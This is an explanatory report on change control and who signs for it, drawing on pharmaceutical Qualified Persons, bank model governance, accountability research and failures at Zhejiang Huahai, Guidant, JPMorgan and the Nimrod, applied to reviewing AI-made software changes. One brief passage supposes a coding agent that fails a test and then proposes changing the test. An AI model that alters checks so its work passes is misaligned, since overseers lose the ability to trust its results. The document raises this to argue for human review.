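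The European Commission's *Annex 16* (2015) makes the QP who certifies a batch responsible for ensuring that the company has evaluated the impact of any change to manufacturing or testing and has completed any extra checks. The certificate itself doesn't mention changes. In the epilepsy tablet example, the company approves the new powder supplier once, but a QP answers for that decision again with every batch. If the purchasing department had switched suppliers without telling anyone, the QP would have a reason to refuse to certify the first batch.

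### What the QP can take on trust

The QP must personally ensure only three fairly administrative things: that the company's authorisation permits the certification, that the company meets any extra national requirements, and that the certification is entered in the register. The European Commission lists 21 further points that the QP is responsible for but may delegate, including supplier audits, complete records, test results and the evaluation of changes.

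The Qualified Person (QP) signs for a great deal of work that other people did. The European Commission accepts that the QP has to rely on the company's quality system, but asks for "on-going assurance that this reliance is well founded". QPs must know in detail the steps they take responsibility for. When they rely on someone else's audit, they should have access to the documents behind it. If several sites make one medicine, a QP at each site can confirm that site's part. The QPs must then agree in writing who is responsible for what, including who assesses the impact of anything that goes wrong.

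Small things often go wrong in manufacturing. If a batch departs unexpectedly from the approved process, a Qualified Person (QP) may still consider certifying it, provided the materials and the finished medicine meet their specifications. The company must also investigate thoroughly, correct the cause and conclude that any effect on quality, safety or efficacy is negligible.

NSF, which advises drug companies, calls the hard decisions a "grey zone", because rejecting an imperfect batch can cause a shortage that harms patients more than the batch would. In its example, an injectable antibiotic turned pink through oxidation. The antibiotic no longer met its specification, so the Commission's exception wouldn't have covered it, but regulators allowed supply to continue.

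### When a certificate is wrong

The 2001 directive lets member states suspend a QP as soon as disciplinary proceedings begin. Austria's medicines law makes it an offence for a QP to breach certain duties, according to the legal database Jusline. The United Kingdom kept the role after it left the EU, and three British professional bodies maintain a *QP Code of Practice* (2025). Under the code, a QP who certifies a batch without ensuring that staff have done the relevant tests commits professional misconduct, even if the failure was unintentional. The QP's professional body can strike them off its register, and the regulator can remove their name from the company's authorisation.

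It is hard to tell how often QPs lose the right to certify, because the cases that reach the news tend to involve companies and their directors. *Batch Release without a QP* reported that a company in Spain released batches for several months without any QP certification. The authorities suspended its authorisation, and the uncertified batches had to be recalled. In Britain, the MHRA's *Disgraced company director convicted of falsifying medicine quality data* describes a director who received suspended prison sentences for falsifying shelf-life data. Neither account shows a QP losing that right.

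### Who answers for a bank's model

In the 2011 banking guidance, the closest equivalent was the model owner, who had "ultimate accountability for model use and performance". The FDIC text made owners responsible for ensuring that a model was properly built and used and had been validated and approved. They also had to identify changed models promptly and give validators all the necessary information. An owner who did not report a change to the car-loan model would have failed in the role, even if the change was good.

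Control staff separate from the model's owner were to have the authority to restrict the model's use, which makes sense because the owner usually works in the business that profits from it.

The 2026 guidance no longer uses the term "model owner". The Federal Reserve now describes good governance as having clear roles and "well-defined accountability", with named individuals responsible for key activities such as development, validation and monitoring. A bank could meet this by naming several people, none of whom is accountable for the model as a whole. The guidance also no longer gives control staff the authority to restrict a model, although reviewers should still have enough standing to get a model changed.

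The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) is the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks. In *Model Risk Management Principles for Banks* (2023), it expects banks that use approved internal models to calculate their capital to give a senior manager overall responsibility for managing model risk. The manager is accountable for the system of controls but does not have to approve each model.

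This responsibility carries personal risk, because the regulator can fine senior managers who fail to take reasonable steps in their area. In 2023 the PRA fined a former chief information officer of TSB, a British bank, £81,620 over the bank's failed move to a new computer system. The PRA found he had not taken reasonable steps to ensure the bank supervised its outsourcing properly.

| Role | Answers for | Consequence for the person | Power to stop a release |
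|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified Person | Each batch | Suspension or loss of the right to certify | Yes, by refusing to certify |
| US model owner, 2011 | One model's use and performance | Up to the bank | Not specified; separate control staff could restrict use |
| US responsible individual, 2026 | An activity, such as validation | Up to the bank | Not specified |
| UK senior manager | The bank's management of model risk | Fine or ban by the regulator | Through seniority |

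### Does accountability improve judgement?

In *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), Lerner and Tetlock reviewed many psychology experiments on whether people judge better when they expect to explain their decisions. They found that accountability often made no difference and sometimes made judgement worse.

People thought harder and more self-critically mainly when they learned, before forming an opinion, that they would have to explain themselves to an audience whose views they didn't know. The audience was also well informed, had a legitimate reason to ask, and cared about accuracy and about how people had reached their decisions. When people knew the audience's views, they tended to agree with them, and when they had already committed themselves, they tended to look for arguments in their own defence.

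A QP meets several of these conditions, since inspectors are well informed and want to see how the company reached its decision. But the QP also has an employer, and it's usually obvious that the employer wants the batch released.

*Accountability and the Perseverance of First Impressions* (Tetlock, 1983) describes an experiment in which participants read the evidence from a murder trial. The evidence they read first influenced them too much, unless they knew before reading that they would have to justify their verdict. Telling them after they had read the evidence didn't help. This suggests that a company should name the signer before an AI system starts work, instead of passing the finished change and its persuasive explanation to whoever is free.

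Accountability can also make people pay attention to the wrong things. Tetlock and Boettger (1989), in *Accountability: A Social Magnifier of the Dilution Effect*, asked people to make predictions about others from a mixture of useful and irrelevant facts. Those who had to justify their predictions gave the irrelevant facts more weight than those who did not. A long, padded explanation may therefore be especially likely to mislead a conscientious signer.

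Experiments also compare accountability for a process with accountability for an outcome. A QP accountable for the process has to show that the checks were adequate, while one accountable for the outcome is judged on whether any patient gets ill. Early studies mostly favoured process accountability. For example, Simonson and Staw (1992) found in *Deescalation Strategies* that people were less committed to a failing investment when they expected to be evaluated on how they made the decision rather than on its result.

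Chang, Atanasov, Patil and colleagues randomly assigned more than a thousand people to different kinds of accountability in a ten-month forecasting tournament (*Accountability and Adaptive Performance Under Uncertainty*, 2017). They reported that people who answered for their accuracy made better forecasts than those who answered for their method, but that the second group was better at sharing useful knowledge with others.

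Forecasters in a tournament find out fairly often whether they were right. A reviewer who approves a change to an online shop may also learn within hours whether it worked, so judging that reviewer partly by results could work well. For the bank's car-loan model, the result takes a year and depends partly on the economy, so it's fairer to ask whether the reviewer did the right checks. The legal regimes also tend to judge process. The PRA's test for a senior manager is whether they took reasonable steps, and a bank can fail even if they did.

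*Accountability and Automation Bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) is probably the study closest to reviewing an AI system's work. Participants did simulated flight tasks with an automated aid that was sometimes wrong. Those held accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions were less likely to follow bad advice or miss a problem that the aid hadn't reported. The tasks were much simpler than reading code, but the finding suggests that the effect of accountability depends on what reviewers are accountable for. A manager who judges reviewers by the number of changes they approve is unlikely to get the same benefit.

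### Signing without control

The main objection to relying on signatures is that the signer may take the blame for a failure they had too little time, knowledge or control to prevent. Elish (2019) calls this a "moral crumple zone". The front of a car crumples to protect the driver, but in an automated system, Elish argues, the nearest human operator can take the blame and so protect the system.

One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but a light in the control room led the operators to believe it was closed. The light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. A green tick next to an AI-made change could mislead a reviewer in the same way if it shows only that the AI system's own tests passed.

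QPs are exposed to this too. According to the trade article *Is Senior Management really responsible for GMP?*, EU authorities used to concentrate on QPs when quality failed, although many QPs are middle managers. GMP Publishing pointed out that the insurance covering a company's directors for wrong decisions usually doesn't cover the QP. The article also describes a Danish case in which inspectors found that a repackaging company had falsified expiry dates and hidden information, and the regulator reportedly wanted the chief executive replaced.

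Defenders of the QP system can reply that it gives the signer much more than the power to sign. The directive requires the company to provide the facilities the QP needs, and to tell the authorities immediately if it replaces the QP unexpectedly. The duty to notify makes it harder to quietly remove a QP who keeps saying no. Uncertified batches must stay at the factory or travel under quarantine, and the European Commission wants physical or electronic safeguards against early release. Under the British code, QPs have a duty to decline batches of a type they don't know enough about, and can ask their professional body for confidential advice if the company puts undue pressure on them.

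Despite these protections, the QP is still usually the company's employee or contractor, and the directive even allows the owner of a manufacturing authorisation to act as the QP if suitably qualified. Refusing to certify a batch can also harm patients by causing a shortage. In the *European QP Association Survey on the Certification of Batches with GMP Issues*, 44% of respondents would be prepared to certify a batch to avoid a shortage even though inspectors had found that a site in its supply chain broke the manufacturing rules. If the product was critical, 60% would. More than 90% thought they would need to contact the authorities first. Only 413 of nearly 1,800 members replied, so the percentages are rough, but they suggest that QPs see refusal as one option among several and want to share the hardest decisions with the authorities.

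### Who could sign for an AI system's change

An AI system has no licence to lose and no money to pay a fine, so the threat of punishment won't make it check more carefully. Recording its name still helps with tracing a fault. The vendor could accept some liability by contract, but it usually knows little about the customer's other systems, so the signature has to come from someone in the organisation that will use the change.

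The person who asked for the change is the obvious candidate to sign for it and knows what it's for, but also wants it released. An independent reviewer is better placed to criticise the work but may not know how people use the program. The program's owner will have to live with the result and can usually stop the release, but may not understand the code.

The arrangement for medicines made at several sites suggests a way to combine them. For the hospital pharmacy's ordering program, the person who requested the five-second limit could confirm that it addresses the freezes. A reviewer could confirm the search for other programs that share the setting and check the tests. The head of the pharmacy's computer systems would then certify the change for release, relying on both confirmations. The three would have to agree beforehand who decides what to do if something unexpected turns up, such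 as a third program that uses the setting. Otherwise, each could reasonably assume that another had dealt with it.

The head of systems wouldn't need to follow every line of code, just as a Qualified Person (QP) doesn't watch every tablet being pressed. But before signing, they should be able to explain, without asking the AI system, why the pharmacy needs the change, what else it affects and how to undo it. They should also know who chose the tests and what happens to an order if the stock database takes six seconds to reply. If they can't answer these questions, they should decline to sign, as a QP should for an unfamiliar type of medicine.

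The pharmacy also needs continuing evidence that the AI system itself is reliable. It could have someone check a sample of the system's past changes in depth, and repeat this when the vendor updates the model. Similarly, the British code requires a QP who takes on a new technology to complete formal training before certifying anything made with it.

The law would not automatically protect a signer at the pharmacy as it protects a QP. If the head of systems holds up a change that the hospital's managers want, the hospital can give the job to someone else without telling a regulator. A hospital that wants the signature to mean something would have to make its own rules, such as blocking unsigned changes in the release software and requiring the board to approve the removal of a signer. It could also check what happened to the last few people who refused to sign.

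## What went wrong in documented changes that caused harm?

Companies have put changes through formal approval and still harmed patients or lost billions of dollars. Few people have counted how often this happens, but the FDA's *General Principles of Software Validation* (2002) gives figures for medical devices. The agency analysed 3,140 device recalls between 1992 and 1998 and attributed 242 of them (7.7%) to software failures. In 192 of those 242 (79%), the fault came from a change made to the software after its first release.

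The count suggests that changing working software is riskier than it looks, but it is old, and devices contain far more software now. It is also weak evidence about change control, because the regulation requiring makers to validate device software took effect only in June 1997, near the end of the period. And it covers recalls, not all the software changes that makers released in those years. The 192 recalls would be much more alarming if makers had released 1,000 changes than if they had released 100,000.

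Individual cases are more useful for explaining why approved changes go wrong. The three below come from a drug maker, a device maker and a bank.

### Valsartan: a new solvent

In November 2011 Zhejiang Huahai Pharmaceutical, a Chinese company that makes the active ingredient in the blood pressure medicine valsartan, approved process change PCRC-11025. The change introduced a particular solvent and was meant to improve the process, increase the yield and lower costs. The main public record is the FDA's warning letter *Zhejiang Huahai Pharmaceutical* (2018), in which the agency blacked out the solvent's name.

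These aims were legitimate and could have been checked against production figures. But the company did not adequately assess whether the solvent could lead to mutagenic impurities, which are contaminants that damage DNA. The company's investigation found that the process needed a substance produced when the solvent breaks down to form NDMA, a probable human carcinogen. NDMA is a nitrosamine, the type of impurity that led regulators to revise Annex 15. The investigation also found that NDMA formed only when three features of the process were all present, so an assessment of the solvent alone could have missed it.

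The company also failed to consider, before approving the change, whether it needed new tests to detect unexpected impurities. Its existing tests for leftover solvent used chromatography, which separates a sample into its components and plots each one as a peak on a chart. The charts for validation batches from 2012 show at least one unidentified peak in the area where NDMA would probably appear. Staff told the FDA's investigators that they had known of a peak there and had treated it as noise.

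The FDA attributes the approval to the company as a whole and doesn't name a department or person. The problem came to light on 6 June 2018, more than six years later, when a customer complained about an unknown peak in its own tests.

GaBI Online's *FDA closes Zhejiang Huahai Pharmaceutical warning letter* (2021) describes a global recall of valsartan, which later grew to include two related drugs from at least ten companies. Patients had been taking a medicine that contained a probable carcinogen, some perhaps for years. It would be very hard to work out how many became ill because of it, since cancer has many causes.

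Huahai argued that predicting NDMA required "an extra dimension over current industry practice", and that other manufacturers had found it in their valsartan too. The FDA replied that common practice doesn't always meet the rules, and that Huahai's valsartan contained significantly more NDMA than the others'. Citeline's *US FDA Warning Letter Hits Huahai For Failure To Prevent Valsartan Contamination* reported that FDA leaders had earlier taken the opposite view, that the company should not have been expected to know.

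The peak weakens the company's defence, because its chemists could have investigated a substance already on the chart without having to predict it. The company had also left impurities unexplained in other cases. Two batches of part-finished valsartan failed a test because of an unknown impurity, which the company planned to identify but never did. It reprocessed the batches and released them for further production.

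However, the solvent can't have been the only source, because the FDA also found NDMA in batches made by a process that didn't use that solvent. The agency criticised the company for not investigating other possible sources, such as reused solvents and shared production lines. Reversing the 2011 change alone might have left some of the contamination. The FDA closed the case in November 2021 after reviewing the company's corrective actions, according to its *Zhejiang Huahai Pharmaceutical* (2021).

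### Guidant: a repair described as minor

An implantable defibrillator sits in a patient's chest, detects dangerous heart rhythms and stops them with an electric shock. In 2002 the US company Guidant discovered that one of its models, the Ventak Prizm 2 DR, could short-circuit when it was supposed to deliver the shock.

Guidant changed the device in April 2002. *Report of the Independent Panel of Guidant Corporation* (Myerburg, Apostolakis and colleagues, 2006), a review that Guidant commissioned from outside experts, found that the company at the time believed it had dealt with the fault but didn't fully understand it. Guidant then found that it needed a second change, and on 13 November 2002 it began fitting an insulating sleeve over a tube in the device.

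Guidant later admitted in court that the purpose of the sleeve was to prevent short circuits. In its August 2003 annual report to the FDA, however, it described the sleeve as a minor alteration and wrote that "device performance is unaffected by this change", according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2010). The description mattered because the Prizm was in the highest-risk class of devices, whose makers need the FDA's approval before making a change that affects safety or effectiveness but can put other changes in an annual report. Guidant pleaded guilty to filing a false and misleading report.

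Guidant also gave a false reason for changes to another defibrillator, the Renewal. The Justice Department's *Medical Device Manufacturer Guidant Sentenced for Failure to Report Defibrillator Safety Problems* quotes prosecutors as saying that Guidant told the FDA it was improving its process, when it was actually responding to short circuits.

The sleeve seems to have worked, since by 2010 there were no reports of short circuits in Prizm devices made with it. Guidant's mistake was to let surgeons go on implanting devices it had already made without the sleeve, about 4,000 of them according to the panel. Guidant shipped 1,300 of these from its own stock and didn't try to get back the others, which were already with its sales staff or in hospitals.

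Guidant had concluded that removing and replacing a defibrillator was more dangerous than leaving it in place. That is a reasonable argument about devices already implanted, because replacing one means another operation, but it doesn't apply to devices still in a warehouse.

The panel found that engineers made most of the decisions about faults, with limited input from doctors. Guidant would tell doctors about a fault if the device was performing worse than predicted, or if the company could recommend a strategy that would improve results for patients. A rare fault didn't meet these criteria, even if it could kill a patient. The panel advised the company never to let good overall reliability figures outweigh the risk of a preventable death.

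On 14 March 2005 Joshua Oukrop, a 21-year-old student, died when his Guidant Prizm defibrillator short-circuited. His doctors told reporters that they learned from Guidant only in mid-May that the company had changed the device three years earlier to fix the problem (The New York Times, *New Report of Problems at Guidant*). In June Guidant recalled about 29,000 defibrillators of three models at the FDA's urging (Meier 2005, *Citing Flaws Maker Recalls Heart Devices*).

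Guidant had by then acknowledged 26 failures of the Prizm 2, including one death, among about 24,000 implanted devices (FDAnews' *Guidant Notifies Physicians Regarding Implantable Defibrillator*), or roughly one in 900. Prosecutors later counted 13 deaths associated with failures of the three models, according to Pharmaceutical Processing World. In January 2011 a judge sentenced Guidant to three years of probation and more than $296 million in fines and forfeiture.

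The false report probably didn't cause these deaths. The court found nothing to suggest that it had harmed anyone, since the sleeve made the device safer and the report came nine months after the change. The more serious effect may have been that the FDA didn't know what to ask. If Guidant had applied for approval in 2002 and given the real reason for the change, a reviewer would have had an obvious question about the devices without the sleeve.

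The panel said Guidant had reported the defects to the FDA as the regulations required. If so, the agency may have had reports of short circuits in one file and a "minor" change in another, with no link between them.

### JPMorgan: a model that halved the risk

Value at risk is an estimate of how much a portfolio could lose over a given period, such as a day, in all but the worst cases. Banks set limits on it and expect a unit that goes over its limit to reduce its risk.

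In January 2012 JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office, the unit that invested the bank's spare cash, went over its value-at-risk limit four days in a row. One of its traders had built up very large positions in credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether borrowers repay their debts. On 30 January the office switched to a new value-at-risk model, and the office's value-at-risk immediately appeared to fall by half, according to the case study *JPMorgan Chase London Whale C*.

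The case study describes the switch as a response to the breach. Golden, the device consultant, would call that a reason rather than a justification, because it explains the timing but isn't evidence that the new model was more accurate.

The review missed an error in a spreadsheet. Treasury & Risk's *Spreadsheet Snags* (2013) reported JPMorgan's own finding that a mistaken formula had lowered the value at risk. The bank apparently found other errors too, since GlobalCapital's *VaR Model Errors Masked Derivatives Losses, Says JPMorgan* refers to a series of operational errors in the new model.

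According to an anonymous case study on the website Forensic Legibility, the formula divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average. If a price rises from 100 to 110, the rise is 10 and the average is 105, so the change is about 9.5%. Dividing by the sum, 210, gives about 4.8%. This error would make every price movement, and therefore the risk, look half as large as it was. If this account is right, a reader could easily have missed the mistake, but working through one example by hand would have revealed it.

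A risk committee approved the model, according to CFO magazine's summary of the bank's task force findings. Some risk managers in the office didn't feel independent enough to challenge its practices, the office's risk committee met infrequently, and a new chief risk officer was still learning the job. Project Finance International's *JPMorgan flaws should ring alarms everywhere* adds that the office was under pressure to keep its reported risk low. US regulators already expected banks to validate a material change to a model before using it. This model was approved, but the approval gave little protection because the people around it had reasons to want a lower figure.

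On 10 May 2012 the bank disclosed a loss of about $2 billion since the start of April, according to an order by the US markets regulator, the SEC. The loss eventually passed $6 billion. It came from the trades rather than the model, and the office also disregarded other limits and warnings. But the new model removed the most direct sign that the positions were too large. The Congressional Research Service's *JP Morgan Trading Losses* also records a concern that the change in reporting may have left investors without adequate information about the risk. The bank soon found that it had implemented the new model badly and went back to the old one.

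### What a better form could have caught

Zhejiang Huahai would probably have gained the most from a better form. Such a form could require staff to list what each new material breaks down into and what those substances could react with in later steps. A box labelled "other effects on quality" wouldn't have helped, because staff who hadn't thought of NDMA would have written "none". A company could now have an AI system draft the list cheaply, although a chemist would still have to check it.

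Another entry could ask for charts from the old and new processes side by side, with an explanation for every peak that appears only in the new one. A reviewer could then notice an unexplained peak without having heard of NDMA. After the inspection, the FDA asked the company for similar procedures, which would compare impurities with historical data so that staff would detect changes caused by new materials or settings. The comparison would only work for substances that the tests can pick up, and the company maintained that NDMA was difficult to detect.

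A form would have helped less in Guidant's case, because someone willing to claim falsely that performance is unaffected can do so on a form too. But a form can make a false answer harder to maintain. If Guidant had been required to list the complaints that prompted the change, the form would have shown short circuits directly above the claim that the sleeve didn't affect safety. An independent reader could have spotted the contradiction without engineering knowledge. If the company had left out the complaints as well, the reader would have needed access to the complaint files.

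A separate entry could cover what will happen to units already made, with one answer for those in use and one for those in stock. Guidant's argument about surgery would have covered the units in use but not those in stock. ISO 13485 now requires a review that covers most of this, but the maker still decides what to do about the devices.

JPMorgan's spreadsheet error could have been caught by a form that required the proposer to account for the whole difference between the old result and the new one. Suppose the limit is $100 million, and the developer runs both models on the same portfolio and makes one change at a time. The invented results look like this:

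| Step | Value at risk |
|---|---|
| Old model | $110 million |
| With more recent prices | $98 million |
| With a new method for positions that offset each other | $88 million |
| New model as built | $44 million |

The two intended changes account for $22 million of the $66 million fall. The remaining $44 million is unexplained and is exactly half of $88 million, which suggests that the developer should look for a stray factor of two. A reviewer who saw only the first and last figures might have accepted a general explanation, such as an overly cautious old model.

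Even this table wouldn't have made the reviewers independent. If they believed their managers wanted the lower figure, they could have accepted "refinements to the method" as an explanation for the last step. A bank would also need rules, such as barring a unit from replacing the measure that limits it and keeping the old limit in force until someone outside the unit has explained why the old and new measures differ.

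The same rule would suit AI-made changes. If a coding agent's work fails a test and the agent then proposes changing the test, the old test should stay in force until a person has decided whether it was wrong.

### Approved changes that did no harm

Investigators usually get involved only after something has gone wrong. If a chemist at another factory had rejected a cheaper solvent in 2011 after looking up its breakdown products, there would have been no recall, warning letter or news story, only a rejected proposal in the company's files. The cases of Zhejiang Huahai, Guidant and JPMorgan therefore can't show how often change control works or which kind of failure is most common.

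Hindsight also makes the mistakes look more obvious than they were. The FDA's investigators knew that the valsartan contained NDMA and where on the chart to look for it, whereas the laboratory staff in 2012 had only an unlabelled peak. To judge how careless the staff were, we would need to know how many other small peaks they had dismissed and how many of those were noise.

An investigator who looks only at changes that caused harm can't tell what share of harmful proposals reviewers stopped. In an invented example, two companies each approve 1,000 changes in a year, and five at each company cause harm. Reviewers at one company also stopped 45 harmful changes, or 90% of the 50 proposed, while reviewers at the other stopped five of the ten proposed. To estimate this difference, the companies would have to keep the proposals that reviewers rejected or altered, and examine a sample to judge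 what would have happened without the review.

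## Does change documentation turn into box-ticking?

Change documentation probably turns into box-ticking at many companies, but nobody seems to have measured how often. The closest figures come from software, where surveys found no link between outside approval and fewer failures, and some approval boards rejected no major changes in a year. Both findings could have explanations other than box-ticking, so it helps to define the term in a way that somebody could check.

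Staff are box-ticking when they would fill in a form the same way whether or not the change was harmful. Suppose staff propose 1,000 changes, and 50 of them would cause harm. If staff search for side effects, they might write "no impact" for 900 safe changes and 10 harmful ones. An approver who reads "no impact" can then put the chance of harm at about 1% (10 in 910) instead of 5%. If staff write "no impact" on all 1,000 forms, the chance stays at 5%, so the approver learns nothing from the form.

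A company could test for box-ticking by mixing the forms for 20 changes that later caused trouble with the forms for 20 that didn't, then asking an engineer who doesn't know the outcomes to sort them. If the engineer does no better than chance, the forms give no useful warning, although the faults may have been impossible to foresee. A single form that missed a problem doesn't prove box-ticking, because an honest search can also miss something.

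Most companies already keep records that would show some cheaper signs:

| Sign | How to measure it | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Many forms give the same reason | Compare the wording | The changes are routine, such as monthly data updates |
| Reviewers approve nearly everything | Count the proposals they rejected or altered | Staff fix or drop bad proposals before the review |
| Staff write the record after the change | Compare the form's dates with the release log | There was an emergency |
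| Reviewers sign very quickly | Compare the time they had the file open with its length | They already knew the change well |

A 40-page file might contain 16,000 words, which take about an hour to read at 250 words a minute. If the log shows that a reviewer signed the file three minutes after opening it, they can't have read much of it. Repeated wording across forms will become a less useful sign of box-ticking as more staff draft their forms with AI, because a language model can word the same empty reason differently every time.

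### Approval boards for software

Many companies send software changes to a change advisory board, which usually includes people from outside the team that wrote the change. *Streamlining change approval*, by DevOps Research and Assessment (DORA), a programme that surveys people who develop and run software, advises against this practice. DORA reported that outside approval slows delivery, and it found no evidence that more formal outside review was associated with fewer failed changes. One explanation, which DORA says its data supported, is that slow approval leads teams to release changes in large batches, which are more likely to go wrong.

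The 2018 book *Accelerate* reached a similar result earlier, using survey data from 2014 to 2017. Outside approval correlated with slower delivery, less frequent releases and slower recovery from failures, but not with the share of changes that failed. The book is quoted in *Change Advisory Boards Don't Work*, a blog post by Octopus Deploy, which sells software-release tools.

These results are correlations, so they don't show how a board affects the failure rate. Octopus Deploy mentions that companies sometimes set up a board after a run of failures. If a new board cut one company's failure rate from 10% of changes to 5%, and another company had always had a 5% rate without a board, a survey would find no difference between them, even though the board worked. The bias could also make boards look more effective than they are, if careful companies are more likely to have both boards and good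 engineers.

The share of failed changes also doesn't measure how bad each failure was, so a board that stopped one disastrous change a year would barely alter it. DORA's summary gives neither the number of people surveyed nor the size of the effects, which makes it harder to judge how much a board could achieve without it showing in the data.

Records of actual changes are better evidence than surveys, and Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has collected them. The FCA's *Implementing technology change* covers more than a million changes that a sample of financial firms made to their live systems in 2019. Boards approved over 90% of the major changes they reviewed, and in some firms the board rejected none all year. Major changes caused incidents 3.8% of the time, compared with 1.6% for all changes. The FCA suggested that many boards may perform a "flight control" role, coordinating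 changes more than checking them.

A high approval rate is weak evidence of box-ticking on its own. Suppose a board receives 1,000 major changes, 86 of which would cause an incident, and it stops 50 of those and approves everything else. Its approval rate is 95%, and 36 of the 950 approved changes (3.8%) cause incidents. This board would look typical in the FCA's data, even though it stopped more than half of the bad changes. A board that never rejects anything is harder to defend, though it might send proposals back for correction.

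The figures for emergency changes may be better evidence of how much the usual checks help. Firms need these changes quickly, often to fix something that has already broken, so they rush some of the checks. Yet only 1.5% caused a new incident, slightly less than the average. If the usual checks caught many faults, we might expect rushed changes to cause noticeably more incidents. But the FCA pointed out that firms may not have recorded a new incident when they already had one open for the same problem, and that staff may be especially careful in an emergency.

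Other figures in the same data support formal governance. Firms whose arrangements for managing change had been in place for more than a year had a lower proportion of incidents than firms with newer ones. The arrangements may improve with practice, or firms with fewer problems may have less reason to replace them.

*The New Change Management*, a report by the advisory firm Forrester, found that effective change management correlated strongly with system availability. Sending every change to a board regardless of risk did not correlate with availability, business results or failures. The first finding may be partly circular if people tend to call their process effective when their systems stay up. The second is consistent with triaging changes by risk, because a board that spends its meeting on corrected labels has less time to review a rewritten payment system.

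DORA still recommends that colleagues review changes and record their comments and approvals in the software the team already uses, with automated tests to catch faults early. The FCA, however, describes manual testing and review by colleagues as prone to human error. Two colleagues who approve each other's changes without reading them would show the same signs of box-ticking as a board that never rejects a change.

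### What inspectors count

Inspection statistics provide only limited evidence about box-ticking. RAPS's *FDA official details top GMP violations cited in inspection reports* gives figures for the 2024 fiscal year from Form 483, the list of problems that FDA investigators give a company after an inspection. Under the manufacturing rules, investigators most often cited failure to follow written procedures (184 times), followed by failure to investigate discrepancies (116 times). Neither figure isolates change control. FDA's *Inspection Observations* also notes that the agency's published spreadsheets leave out forms that investigators prepare by hand.

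Warning letters, which are more serious, have the same limitation. Bioprocess Online (2025) reported that the FDA most often cited inadequate identity testing of ingredients, in 49 letters. It also listed the section on production procedures, but that section covers much besides changes.

The FDA Group, a consultancy, analysed 33 audits between August and November 2025 and summarised them in *What Our Auditors Are Finding Lately*. Auditors found problems with documentation and change control in 70% of the audits, more than in any other category. None of the findings in any category was critical, and about 60% were minor. The companies were not a random sample, and because the category combines documentation with change control, the 70% figure doesn't show how often change control itself failed.

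A larger difficulty is that these counts mostly measure how often investigators cite companies for ignoring their own procedures. Staff who fill in every box without thinking have followed the procedure and may pass inspection. Citations for failing to investigate are closer to a measure of box-ticking, because the company had a sign of trouble and didn't pursue it, as when chemists at Zhejiang Huahai treated the unexplained peak as noise.

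### Screenshots and tests

The FDA has also reconsidered what records should contain. *Computer Software Assurance for Production and Quality Management System Software* (2026) is its non-binding advice on the software that device makers use to run their factories and quality systems, not the software inside devices. The FDA says a record of testing "need not include more evidence than necessary" for the risk, and it prefers system logs and audit trails to paper copies and screenshots. The law firm Hogan Lovells described the September 2025 version as a shift from traditional, prescriptive validation in *FDA finalizes computer software assurance guidance for production and quality system software*.

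Suppose a factory installs a program that prints expiry dates on packs of catheters. In a scripted test, the tester follows 30 written steps and might save a screenshot of each. The screenshots show that the tester followed the script, but the script may contain nothing that could make the program fail. In an unscripted test, the tester tries to make the program fail, and might enter 29 February, cut the power halfway through a print run or open the same order on two computers.

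The FDA accepts both methods and expects more rigour where a failure could compromise safety. A wrong expiry date could do that, so the maker might use both.

Even an unscripted test can produce an uninformative record, such as "Explored the program for two hours, no issues found". The FDA therefore recommends recording the program's intended use, the risk, a description of the tests, any problems, a conclusion, and who did the testing and when. If the description lists the dates the tester tried, such as 29 February, a colleague can see that nobody tried a pack with no expiry date.

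One of the FDA's examples shows why an empty approval can be worse than none. A program orders materials for a production line and delivers them. If a qualified person checks the materials before use, the manufacturer can treat a failure of the program as an intermediate risk and test the program less. If the program also does the checking, the risk is high. The lower rating depends on the person actually checking, so if they sign without looking, the manufacturer has tested a high-risk program as if it were a lower-risk one. The same could happen with an AI-made change if the team runs fewer tests because it expects the reviewer to catch mistakes, and the reviewer looks less closely because the tests passed.

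### Surgical checklists

Surgery is a useful comparison because hospitals can count deaths and complications. Many use a World Health Organization checklist, on which staff confirm details such as the patient's identity and the site of the operation. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved by the World Health Organization Surgical Safety Checklist* reviews 25 studies and reports that the checklist did not consistently reduce adverse events after surgery.

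Tillman and colleagues compared 6,935 American patients in the years before and after a hospital introduced a surgical checklist. Mortality was 0.9% before and 1% after. Surgical-site infections fell from 3.13% to 2.96%, a difference that chance could easily explain. After bowel surgery, they fell from 24.1% to 11.5%, which was statistically significant. But the study looked at seven kinds of surgery, and seven independent comparisons at the usual 5% level have about a 30% chance of producing at least one false positive. The hospital also trained and coached its surgical teams, so any real improvement may not be due to the checklist.

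*Effect of an Office-Based Surgical Safety System on Patient Outcomes*, a small study of operations in doctors' offices, had a much better result. Complications fell from 15.1 per 100 patients among the 212 treated before the checklist to 2.72 among the 180 treated after it. The study had no control group, and the first period may have been unusually bad, so the true effect could be much smaller.

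However, this study measured what staff did as well as what they wrote. Staff marked the correct site and side on the skin of 97.8% of patients, up from 69.9%, which is a change in practice. They also completed 87% of the items on the average checklist, though that figure alone could reflect box-ticking.

The 2011 banking guidance suggested a sign that reviewers have influence. A company could look for a similar sign that its impact assessments have influence by counting how often, according to its change records, an assessment led somebody to add a test, warn another department or alter the change.

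### A safety case for an aircraft that was "safe anyway"

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire in mid-air over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave investigated the wider causes and published *The Nimrod Review* (2009). Between 2001 and 2005, the manufacturer, BAE Systems, and a Ministry of Defence team had prepared a safety case for the aircraft, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use.

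The executive summary, reprinted as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, explains that the people involved assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards open, including the fire risk from the hot pipe that ignited the fuel. The ministry's team later classed that risk as tolerable. An independent adviser approved BAE Systems' work without reading any of its reports.

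The UK Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases* lists factual errors in the safety case, which presented a dangerous aircraft as if it were safe. The safety case relied on fire detection and suppression in the part of the aircraft where the fire started, which had neither. It described the hot pipe as in use only while the engines started, although crews used it routinely throughout flight. It put the chance of a leak from a fuel coupling at one in a million flying hours, when by 2006 the fleet was having about one leak a fortnight.

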